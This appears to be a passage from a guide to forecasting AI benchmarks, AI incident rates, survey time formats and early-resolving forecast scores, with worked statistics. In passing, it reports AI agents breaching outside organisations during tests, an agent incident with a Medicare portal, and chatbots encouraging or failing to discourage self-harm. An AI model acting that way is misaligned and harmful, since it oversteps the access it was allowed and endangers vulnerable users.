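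A model's score can depend as much on how it is tested as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that a model has to work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup with features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's announcement gives only the higher score and explains in a footnote that its setup changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". A question about whether any model would pass 90% in September would have resolved Yes on the setup with OpenAI's features and No on the standard one.

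Two runs with the same score can solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web app and one on Epoch AI's own setup. Each solved six of the 48 problems (13%), but together they solved eight (17%). A forecasting question that counts the best of many attempts at each problem will therefore resolve to a higher score than one that allows a single attempt. The Manifold market on the best Tier 4 score excludes best-of-many results, because mathematicians don't get to submit several answers and have only the correct one counted.

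A model's budget has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more, for between $363 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. By October 29, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved by anyone, with or without AI. A question about the share of problems solved could therefore resolve to 3%, 7% or 25%, depending on its wording.

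The Manifold market on the best Tier 4 score has a more complicated cost limit, under which an AI system may not spend more than people would need to be paid for the same result. Suppose mathematicians would charge $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000 to solve the four problems on a test, and the AI solves three. Its budget is the cost of the three cheapest, $6,000, plus $3,000 for the one it failed, or $9,000 in all. The idea is sensible, but somebody has to estimate the human cost of every problem, and careful people could easily disagree.

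Finally, a model can become too capable for the test to measure. If it succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, its 50% time horizon is longer than nearly all of METR's tasks. METR warns on its chart's page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Yet the Manifold market on events in 2026 includes the question of whether METR's 50% time horizon will exceed 20 hours, and traders gave this a 96% chance in June. If METR publishes "at least 16 hours" for every strong model, the question won't resolve Yes, however capable the models are. If it publishes an uncertain estimate of 25 hours, the question could resolve Yes based on an estimate that METR considers unreliable.

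### A checklist for benchmark questions

The notes below use FrontierMath Erdős as an example. The question is how many of the 68 problems the best model will have solved by the end of 2027.

1. **Version.** Name the problem set and say what happens if its owner changes it. For the Erdős problems, the criteria could accept a corrected statement of one of the 68 but exclude any problems added later.
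2. **Test setup.** Say which setup counts, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. "Epoch AI's official benchmark run, with one attempt per problem" excludes the three extra solutions from Epoch AI's further attempts.
3. **Who may report.** Decide whether a company's own result is enough, and set a deadline for testing. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, 25% against 55%, so there is no sign that access helped, but an outside run avoids the doubt. A rule such as "models released before January 1, 2028 and tested by March 31" deals with late results.
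4. **Cost limits.** A fixed sum is easier to check than a comparison with human wages. The official limit of $300 per problem works here. If Epoch AI raises it, the question needs to say whether the new limit applies.
5. **Withdrawal.** AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April of that year, and the question ended without an answer. A writer can let the last official score stand, name a second evaluator or annul the question. Letting the last score stand makes sense if the owner retires a benchmark because models have solved it, but not if the owner withdraws it because the problems were wrong.

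## Forecasting the rate of AI incidents

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. A resolver can check a benchmark score on a single day, but a rate of incidents has to be counted over a period. No qualifying incident happens on most days, so "the incident rate on December 31" has no meaning unless that period is specified.

Suppose the kind of incident a question covers happens 1.5 times a quarter on average, or six times a year. A question writer could choose any of three targets.

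| Target | Example | Forecast at six incidents a year | Can the value fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | Will a qualifying incident happen this quarter? | 78% | No |
| Number of incidents | How many will happen this quarter? | 1.5 on average | Only if someone corrects the records |
| Trailing 12-month count | On December 31, how many will have happened in the past 12 months? | 6 on average | Yes, as old incidents drop out |

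Asking whether at least one incident will occur works best when incidents are rare. If they average six a year, the chance of at least one in 12 months is 99.8%, so people would learn little from the answer. Asking how many will occur distinguishes a quarter with one incident from a quarter with ten.

A trailing count read on December 31 equals the count for the calendar year, and forecasters know most of it before that date. In January, the chance that the year's count will be ten or more is 8%. If seven incidents have happened by the end of September, the chance rises to 19%, because only three more are needed. The trailing count is more likely to reach ten at some time during the year than to be ten or more on the last day, because it can fall after reaching ten.

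### The Poisson model and clustering

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident forecasting is an established practice in other safety-critical fields, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently at a constant hazard rate. If the average number in the window is m, the probability of exactly n incidents is

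P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. With m = 1.5, the chance of no incident is e^(−1.5), or 22%, which leaves 78% for at least one.

The negative binomial distribution allows for incidents that come in clusters. It has a second input, the dispersion parameter α, and its variance is m + αm². When α is zero, it is the same as the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 1.5 and α = 1, the variance is 3.75 and the formula becomes

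P(n) = 0.4 × 0.6^n

| Incidents in the quarter | Poisson | Negative binomial, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% |
| 3 | 13% | 9% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 13% |
| At least one | 78% | 60% |

The two columns have the same average, but clustering makes both quiet quarters and very bad ones more common. A forecaster who knows only the average and assumes independence will therefore assign too much probability to "at least one" and too little to "four or more". For "at least one", the share of past quarters with an incident is a safer base rate than the average count. The negative binomial also suits a forecaster who thinks incidents are independent but isn't sure of their rate.

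### Why one cause can produce many incidents

Thousands of businesses can use the same AI model, so a single fault may cause harm in many places within days. A new tool can have the same effect. People copied deepfake software thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub, after which no single company could withdraw it. Reports can also cluster when a company reviews its old records and finds several incidents, even if they happened months apart.

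An incident can also make the next one less likely. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days.

Dividing the variance of past counts by their mean is a quick check for clustering. The ratio should be about 1 if incidents are independent. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers build mainly from news reports. For monthly counts by date of incident, the ratio was 1.2, close to Poisson. Elsewhere the paper gives ratios of 12 to 14, apparently for counts by date of report. If so, most of the clustering came from the timing of press coverage rather than the timing of the incidents.

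### Incidents that nobody has disclosed yet

A resolver can count only public incidents. Suppose each incident has a 60% chance of being public by resolution day. The quarter then averages 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, public incidents, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, down from 78%. With the negative binomial distribution, the chance falls from 60% to 47%, or to 36% if all of a quarter's incidents become public together or not at all, as might happen when one company is responsible for them.

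An empty record at the end of the quarter is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Under the Poisson model, the expected number of hidden incidents is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, regardless of how many are visible. Even if the resolver sees none, there is a 45% chance that at least one has happened but is not yet public.

Delays vary greatly by type of incident. Abraham and colleagues report an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A deepfake has to circulate to do harm, so the public often sees it at once. Self-driving delays have a long tail, and the curve the researchers fitted to them implies a median of only about 17 days.

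That curve also shows how much a waiting period would help. The table applies the curve to a rate of 1.5 incidents per quarter, spread evenly over the quarter.

| Wait after the quarter ends | Share of incidents public | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 59% |
| 90 days | 78% | 69% |
| 180 days | 84% | 72% |
| One year | 89% | 74% |
| Until everything is public | 100% | 78% |

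Waiting the first 90 days gains more than waiting another nine months. If the delays include later articles about crashes that were already known, the true shares are higher than these. The AI Incident Database's page on reporting lag gives only the gap between an incident and its first report, which is the better figure for setting a waiting period.

Three cases from 2026 show how long incidents involving the largest AI companies can take to emerge.

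| Case | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | June | September |
| Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations during tests | From April | July 30 |
| Google's case | May | September, when confirmation came |

Based on these cases alone, a resolver working on July 1 would have answered No to "Will at least one incident happen in the second quarter?", but one who waited until the end of September would have answered Yes.

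### Date of occurrence or date of report

As with a single milestone, it matters whether a question uses the date of occurrence or the date of report, but for a count the choice can move many events from one window to another. All three cases in the table occurred at least partly in the second quarter of 2026 but were reported in the third, so a count by date of report would include none of them in the second quarter.

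Counting by date of report lets a question resolve soon after the window closes, because an incident that comes to light later belongs to a later window. But the count then depends on when companies and journalists choose to publish. A forecaster can also have evidence about the count before the window opens, such as a rumour of an investigation that will soon end.

Counting by date of occurrence is closer to what most people mean by a rate of incidents, but it needs a waiting period. A workable rule is "incidents dated in 2027 in the AI Incident Database as it stands on June 30, 2028". The forecaster should then predict the number recorded by that day rather than the number that happened. If she expects ten incidents and thinks 80% will be in the database by then, she should forecast eight.

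The same adjustment can be reversed to estimate how many incidents have really happened. If three incidents are public and 60% are usually public by this stage, a rough estimate is five. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, and they use it because reports of disease also arrive late. It works badly if disclosure habits have changed. It also gives an estimate of zero when no incidents are public, which is too confident, as the 45% above shows.

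### How two databases define and date incidents

Most published counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The system need not be the main cause. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for events that caused actual harm, including violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to such harm.

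| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How entries arise | People submit documents and editors review them | Software groups news articles and AI models classify them |
| A near miss | Incident | Usually a hazard |
| Timing | Editors assign a date, preferably that of the event | The system processes news events from the past one to four days |
| Later coverage | Editors add it to the existing entry | Can become a separate entry |
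| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the OECD monitor's total at about 9,200 without hazards and about 14,500 with them. A question that says "according to the OECD monitor" without mentioning hazards leaves open which total applies.

Editors of the AI Incident Database date an incident by when the harmful event happened, if they can, or by when the harm began if it is ongoing. If neither date is known, they may use the date of a lawsuit or recall, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the date of the article they are working from. A count by "incident date" is therefore partly a count by date of report. This matters most for incidents nobody can date, such as a hiring program that has unfairly rejected applicants for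 years.

The editors also decide what counts as a separate incident. A later lawsuit over the same event is not a new incident. A similar event involving the same system may be a "variant" of an existing incident, but editors can give it its own entry if it has distinct victims or consequences. A coordinated campaign can have one entry for the whole operation and another for an especially important part of it. Anthropic's breaches could plausibly count as one incident or several, so a question with a threshold should include its own rule for counting repeated events.

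The OECD monitor is more likely to count the same incident more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries increased almost tenfold and cases threefold, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

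Past totals can change in both databases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating the figures for earlier years. Most changes are probably additions, but editors may remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging two names for the same company can change its count even when there are no new incidents. The criteria for a question about a count should specify the day on which the count will be read and whether later corrections matter. Counts for two years are easiest to compare if each is read the same length of time after its year ended.

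Both databases rely heavily on the press, and an official list could be a better source. Metaculus has asked whether the US government will maintain a public list of AI safety incidents on January 1, 2030. In October 2025, the forecast from 37 people was 58.5% (Metaculus, *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents*, 2025).

### Questions and forecasts built on incident records

A Manifold market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, offered window questions about different kinds of incident. An incident counted if it occurred in 2025, even if that was before the market opened. A "serious" incident had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage.

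The market also required that an incident be "directly attributed" to a problem with an AI system or to its misuse. One commenter doubted that anything would ever meet this requirement, and thought the result would reflect the resolver more than AI. The requirement is stricter than the AI Incident Database's, so a forecaster who took a base rate from the database would have overestimated the chance of a Yes.

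Abraham and colleagues used the same database to forecast self-driving incidents for the year from March 2025. Their central estimate was 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. They acknowledge that the negative values come from the method, which treats a count as if it could take any value. A Poisson distribution with the same average avoids this and gives a 45% chance of no incidents in a month and a 95% chance of two or fewer. The forecast year ended in February 2026, but because delays averaged 170 days, a check soon afterwards would have found fewer incidents than a later one.

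*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) made a longer forecast, using the OECD's monthly incident counts from January 2018 to October 2024 to project three scenarios for 2030. In the worst scenario, incidents could exceed 2,500 a month, while in the best, strong regulation brings them below the level at the time of the forecast. Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored, since nearly any outcome falls between the extremes.

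In November 2024, one month after the data behind that forecast ended, the OECD replaced the older software that produced the series with large language models. It later began to reclassify past entries. Its methodology page gives an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 10 in another, which would be roughly 900 or 300 a month. Anyone who compares the 2030 figure with the forecast will have to work out how much of the difference comes from the new method.

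### More harm, more use or more news

The AI Incident Database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the security blog RockCyber, which cites the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. If incidents were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 50 between two such years, so the increase of 129 needs some other explanation. It doesn't follow that AI became more dangerous to use. The count is the product of three things:

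recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

The count of recorded incidents rose by a factor of 1.55. If the share of incidents that were recorded stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22% if use doubled and rose by 55% if use didn't change. Adjusting for use can make a large difference over time. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, a drop that can't be calculated from yearly deaths alone.

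Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from risk in chatbot conversations about self-harm. They estimated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7, but the share fell from 60% to 33%.

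The estimated fall in harm per use comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on how its own models respond, which the researchers assumed also held for other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they put 59% on use rising while harm per use fell, 10% on both rising, and 32% on no clear classification. Someone planning crisis services would still care most about the total, which rose.

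Self-driving cars allow a better adjustment because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat while the rate per mile drifted down, although the decline could easily be due to chance. The calculated rate is somewhat too high because the count includes some incidents outside California, while the mileage covers only California.

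The share of incidents that reach a database can also change. California requires reports of self-driving collisions, and these had almost no correlation (0.12) with the monthly numbers in the AI Incident Database. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions dropped to nearly zero, but the database showed an increase in self-driving incidents over the same period. The researchers attribute this increase to media coverage.

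Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news is one way to adjust for media attention. The OECD talk *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents has gone up but their share of all AI-related events in the news has stayed stable. This makes it less likely that AI news has become more negative. However, the share can't separate the effect of media attention from that of wider AI use, which probably leads to both more harm and more news.

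*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's data into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its count rises, as when it goes from 20 incidents out of 100 to 30 out of 200. A question about whether privacy incidents will "increase" therefore needs to specify whether it means their share or their count.

New reporting laws could raise the recorded share, but the increase may be small. Mengesha and colleagues don't expect the incident-reporting rules in the EU, California and New York to add much to the public record, noting that they don't require authorities to publish individual reports.

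Suppose a forecaster starts with the example of 1.5 incidents a quarter and expects use to grow by 50% over the next year, incidents per use to fall by 20%, and the recorded share to stay the same. The new average is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.8 a quarter. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one incident rises from 78% to 83%, and the chance of four or more rises from 7% to 11%, even though each use of AI has become safer.

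## How the question's time format changes forecasters' answers

A survey can ask "What is the probability by 2040?" or "By what year is it 50% likely?" The first answer is a percentage and the second is a date, but both are points on the same curve, which shows the forecaster's probability that the milestone will be reached by each year. A forecaster who gives 50% for 2040 has to name 2040 as her 50% date, and if she gives only 30% for 2040, her 50% date has to be later.

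The same logic applies to a group. Everyone who gives at least a 50% chance by 2040 must have a 50% date of 2040 or earlier, and everyone else must have a later one. If a researcher randomly splits a large group and asks each half a different one of the two questions, the share of one half who give at least 50% by 2040 should match the share of the other half who name 2040 or an earlier year.

### AI Impacts' experiment

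AI Impacts has run this kind of test in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Half got a fixed-years format, which for most milestones asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities format, which asked in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace explains in *FAQ* that each researcher had the same format throughout to reduce confusion. The experiment can therefore show that two similar groups answer differently, but not whether the same person would give inconsistent answers in the two formats.

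The most prominent milestone was high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 34. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting didn't create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the medians.

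| Question about high-level machine intelligence | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% |
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 |

The fixed-years group put both the 10% date and the 50% date twice as far away. (This milestone used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which AI Impacts kept so that results would stay comparable.)

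The gap also appears for narrower milestones, such as when machines could fully take over the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 2043 was 50%, so about half the group gave it at least that much. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of the group named 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% date. The two shares should have been equal if the format made no difference. The gap was smaller for the automation of all occupations, where the fixed-years group gave a median probability of 10% within 50 years and the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 40 years for reaching 10%.

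Asking about fixed years also produced later predictions in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern in 2016 among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so it isn't limited to AI experts. AI Impacts calls this "modest evidence" and doesn't know which format gives more reliable answers. Incentives to misreport are unlikely to explain the pattern, because the 2023 survey offered researchers a flat $50 and nobody scored their forecasts.

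### A survey that found no difference

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues ran a similar experiment in May 2024 with 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.882). If the format had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 88% of the time.

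In the raw answers, fixed dates seem to have produced a flatter curve than fixed probabilities, higher at first and lower later on. AI researchers given fixed dates had median answers of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those given fixed probabilities had median dates of 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The fixed-dates group therefore gave a lower probability for 2100, as in AI Impacts' surveys. But its 25% for 2034 was higher than the 18% found by drawing a straight line between the other group's answers for 2030 and 2050.

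A survey designer therefore can't assume that forecasters will always give later predictions when asked about fixed years, and can't correct for the format by subtracting 17 years. The effect may depend on the milestone and on which dates the question lists.

### The edition published in 2026

AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth edition of its survey, in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042. The date for automating all occupations was 2098.

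These headline dates don't show whether the gap between time formats has persisted, because a combined date can move five years earlier even if the gap narrows, widens or stays the same. Measuring the change in the gap would require separate results for each format.

The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 reflects the change from tasks to occupations, not the time format. Bouchard cited a 69-year gap for this change from the 2023 survey, about four times the gap between time formats. The wording may not be the only cause, because the 2023 survey told people to assume no major disruption to science only when it asked about tasks, and it asked about several specific jobs just before it asked about all occupations.

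### From thousands of answers to one date

The 2023 survey's best-known result, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, depends on how Grace and colleagues combined the two formats. They gave the formats equal weight because they had no evidence that either was better. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone 2057, so someone who trusted one format more could defend any date in between with the same data.

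Half the respondents had answered about set years and half about set probabilities, so the researchers needed a full curve of probability over time for each person before they could combine the formats. They fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%.

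A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski found one respondent who thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%, which reduces the chance that the event takes longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. But when he switched to curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined results hardly changed.

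The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose three forecasters give a milestone 2%, 10% and 60% by some early date. The median is 10%, but the one high forecast pulls the mean up to 24%. By a later date they give 20%, 95% and 99%. The median is then 95%, but the one low forecast pulls the mean down to 71%. The mean therefore produces a flatter combined curve than the median. In the actual survey, the mean fixed-years probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10 years was 18%, and the median was 10%.

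Adamczewski compared the original method with his own, which takes the median and merges the questions on tasks and occupations.

| Milestone and method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues' own 50% date for occupations is 2116. The year 2843 is almost pure extrapolation, since the fixed-years group gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away. The 2073 in the last row covers a broader question than the 2047 figure, so it isn't a correction of it. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, but he is much surer that reports should show how far experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ranged from 1% to 60%.

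Averaging the dates works badly. Some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, and the mean answer for when high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years. Even without such entries, a few distant dates can dominate the mean. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey, with answer options that started at 2012, in which the median 50% date for a similar milestone was 2040 and the mean was 2081. That survey asked only for years at fixed probabilities, so nobody can tell how much later its dates would have been if it had asked for probabilities at fixed years.

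### Neglect of the window's length

Forecasters answering window questions can also go wrong by paying too little attention to the deadline. The best-known example comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes Barbara Mellers's research on forecasts of whether the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad would fall from power.

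| Group | Within three months | Within six months | Implied chance in months four to six if he survives the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the regular forecasters it is (41 − 40) / 60, or about 2%, which implies that a government with a 40% chance of falling in one quarter would have almost no chance of falling in the next. At a constant hazard rate, a 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six. The superforecasters' 15% implies 28%, not far from the 24% they gave. A crisis can ease, so the hazard rate may well fall, but a fall from 40% to 2% is hard to explain.

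The AI researchers in the 2023 survey did much better at adjusting their probabilities to the length of the window. Their median probability of high-level machine intelligence was 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. At a constant rate, the 10% would have risen to only 19% and 34%. They also saw all three deadlines together, which makes the difference between them harder to overlook than when a forecaster sees only one, such as "within six months".

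Language models have made similar mistakes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, which a record cannot do. GPT-4 is now old, and later models may be more consistent.

### What might explain the gap

Several things could make fixed years produce later dates, and each predicts something a survey could test.

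Doubt that the milestone will ever happen may explain the gap between the formats. In the fixed-years format, doubters can give a low probability. The fixed-probabilities format asks when the milestone will be 50% likely, which implies that it eventually will be, so they may name a year they don't believe in. If this is the cause, the gap should be largest for the milestones forecasters doubt most and should shrink if the question offers "never" as an answer. Dreksler and colleagues' fixed-probabilities format had no such option, which they say may have made its dates too early. But doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large for retail salespeople, whose work the median fixed-years respondent thought 90% likely to be automatable by 2073.

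Some people may read "within 10, 20 and 50 years" as three separate periods. Someone who answers 20%, 30% and 50% may mean a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the following thirty years. Their 50% date would then be 20 years away, but the survey records it as 50 years. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, although a longer window starting today can't have a lower probability than a shorter one. Seven of them also gave fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, which is consistent with this misreading. When the three numbers happen to rise, the answers don't reveal the mistake. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when the question says that each period includes the earlier ones.

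Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest to forecasters that the milestone is decades away. A survey could test this by asking some people about 2, 5 and 10 years instead. If the listed years do act as a hint, this group should give a higher probability for 10 years than the group asked about 10, 20 and 50.

Forecasters may **neglect the window's length**. If they adjust too little for the deadline, their fixed-years curve should be too flat, with probabilities too high for early dates and too low for late ones. The answers about subjective experience resemble this pattern, but those about high-level machine intelligence don't. Even at 10 years, the fixed-years group gave only 10%, while a straight line between the other group's answers gives about 23%.

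More than one of these causes may affect forecasters' answers. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and the same method could show how they interpret the deadlines.

Even a good explanation of why the formats produce different answers wouldn't show which is more accurate. Outcomes can help, but early results may mislead, because any method that leans toward early dates looks good when progress is fast, even if the reasoning behind the answers is poor. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able, within 27 years, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human input. If the proof announced in September 2026 holds up and meets that condition, the forecast was far too late, and whichever format gave earlier dates will look better.

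### A procedure for checking answers

The steps below suit a survey, but a forecaster can also use them alone.

1. Ask for the probability that the milestone will never happen, or won't happen this century. This gives doubters a place to put their doubt before they have to name any dates.
2. Ask about at least three deadlines together, and explain that each window starts today. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone 15% before 2030, 35% before 2035 and 60% before 2045.
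3. Check that the probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later. If they do, ask the forecaster what she meant before deleting anything, because she may have read the windows as separate periods.
4. Work out the chance for each later period, given that the milestone hasn't happened before it. Here it is (35 − 15) / 85, or 24%, for 2030 to 2034. If she had given 16% instead of 35% before 2035, it would have been only 1%, and she should be able to say why the danger or promise would fade so quickly.
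5. Later in the survey, ask the same person for her 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Half the respondents should get the steps in the opposite order, so that the first answers still provide a clean comparison between formats.
6. Convert one set of answers into the other. The forecaster gave 35% before 2035 and 60% before 2045, so her 50% date must lie between them. A constant rate from one deadline to the next puts it in 2040. The conversion works in reverse too: 10% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2040 imply 35% by the start of 2035.
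7. Show her any conflict and let her decide which answer to change. If she named 2033 as her 50% date, she could be told: "You gave 35% before 2035, but you also said it would be 50% likely by 2033." Averaging the two would hide the conflict and might produce a number she doesn't believe.
8. Save the original answers and publish the medians for each format alongside any combined date.

A similar check is possible when forecasters give a level in one question and a date in another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the experts' two forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon implied a sharp slowdown after 2026, and the public's implied an even sharper one. The public's median date for reaching eight hours was 2037, which implies about one doubling every seven years after 2026. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. Some members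 of the public may have had a reason to expect progress almost to stop, and the Institute could have checked by showing them both of their answers and asking.

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about AI. But if her 50% date depends on the question's phrasing, at least one of her answers doesn't express what she believes.

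## Scoring forecasts on questions that can resolve early

Most forecasting sites let people change their forecasts at any time, so a site has to combine a person's forecasts on a question into one score. Sites usually score the forecast that stands on each day and average the daily scores. The number of days is known from the start on a point-in-time question, but a window question can resolve Yes early, and the site then has to decide whether the remaining scheduled days count toward the average.

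### Why the average can't stop at the resolution date

Suppose a question asks whether AI will reach a milestone within a year. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it happens in the first half of the year and a 10% chance that it happens in the second half, or 30% overall. She forecasts on the first day and again halfway through. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that if the question resolves Yes early, it does so exactly at the halfway point. If the milestone hasn't happened by then, her honest second forecast is 10/80, or 12.5%.

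If a forecaster plans to update her forecast halfway through the window, and the site averages her daily scores only up to resolution, a Yes before the update means that her first forecast determines her whole score. If the question stays open for the full window, the first forecast determines half of it.

| Outcome | Probability | Weight of the first forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first half | 20% | 1 |
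| Yes in the second half | 10% | 1/2 |
| No | 70% | 1/2 |

Under the Brier score, a first forecast of G therefore adds, on average,

0.2 × (1 − G)² + 0.1 × ½(1 − G)² + 0.7 × ½G² = 0.25(1 − G)² + 0.35G²

a(1 − G)² + bG² is lowest when G = a/(a + b), here 0.25/0.60, or 42%. She believes the probability is 30%, but she does best by starting at 42% and dropping to 12.5% halfway. Starting at 42% instead of 30% improves her expected score from 0.198 to 0.190, whereas under a proper scoring rule it would make her expected score worse.

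Metaculus avoids the problem by dividing by the question's scheduled length. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, when a question resolves early, the forecaster gets a score of zero for the time between its resolution and its scheduled close, and the zeros count in the average. The first forecast then has a weight of one half in all three outcomes, and the best first forecast is 30%. The zeros don't affect the incentive, because the forecaster gets them whatever she predicted.

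Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only in 2030. If scores were averaged only over the days before resolution, forecasters could game the question by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question, whose weight the site has to set in advance. Stopping the average at resolution gives extra weight to the days before an early Yes, and nobody knows which days those are until it happens.

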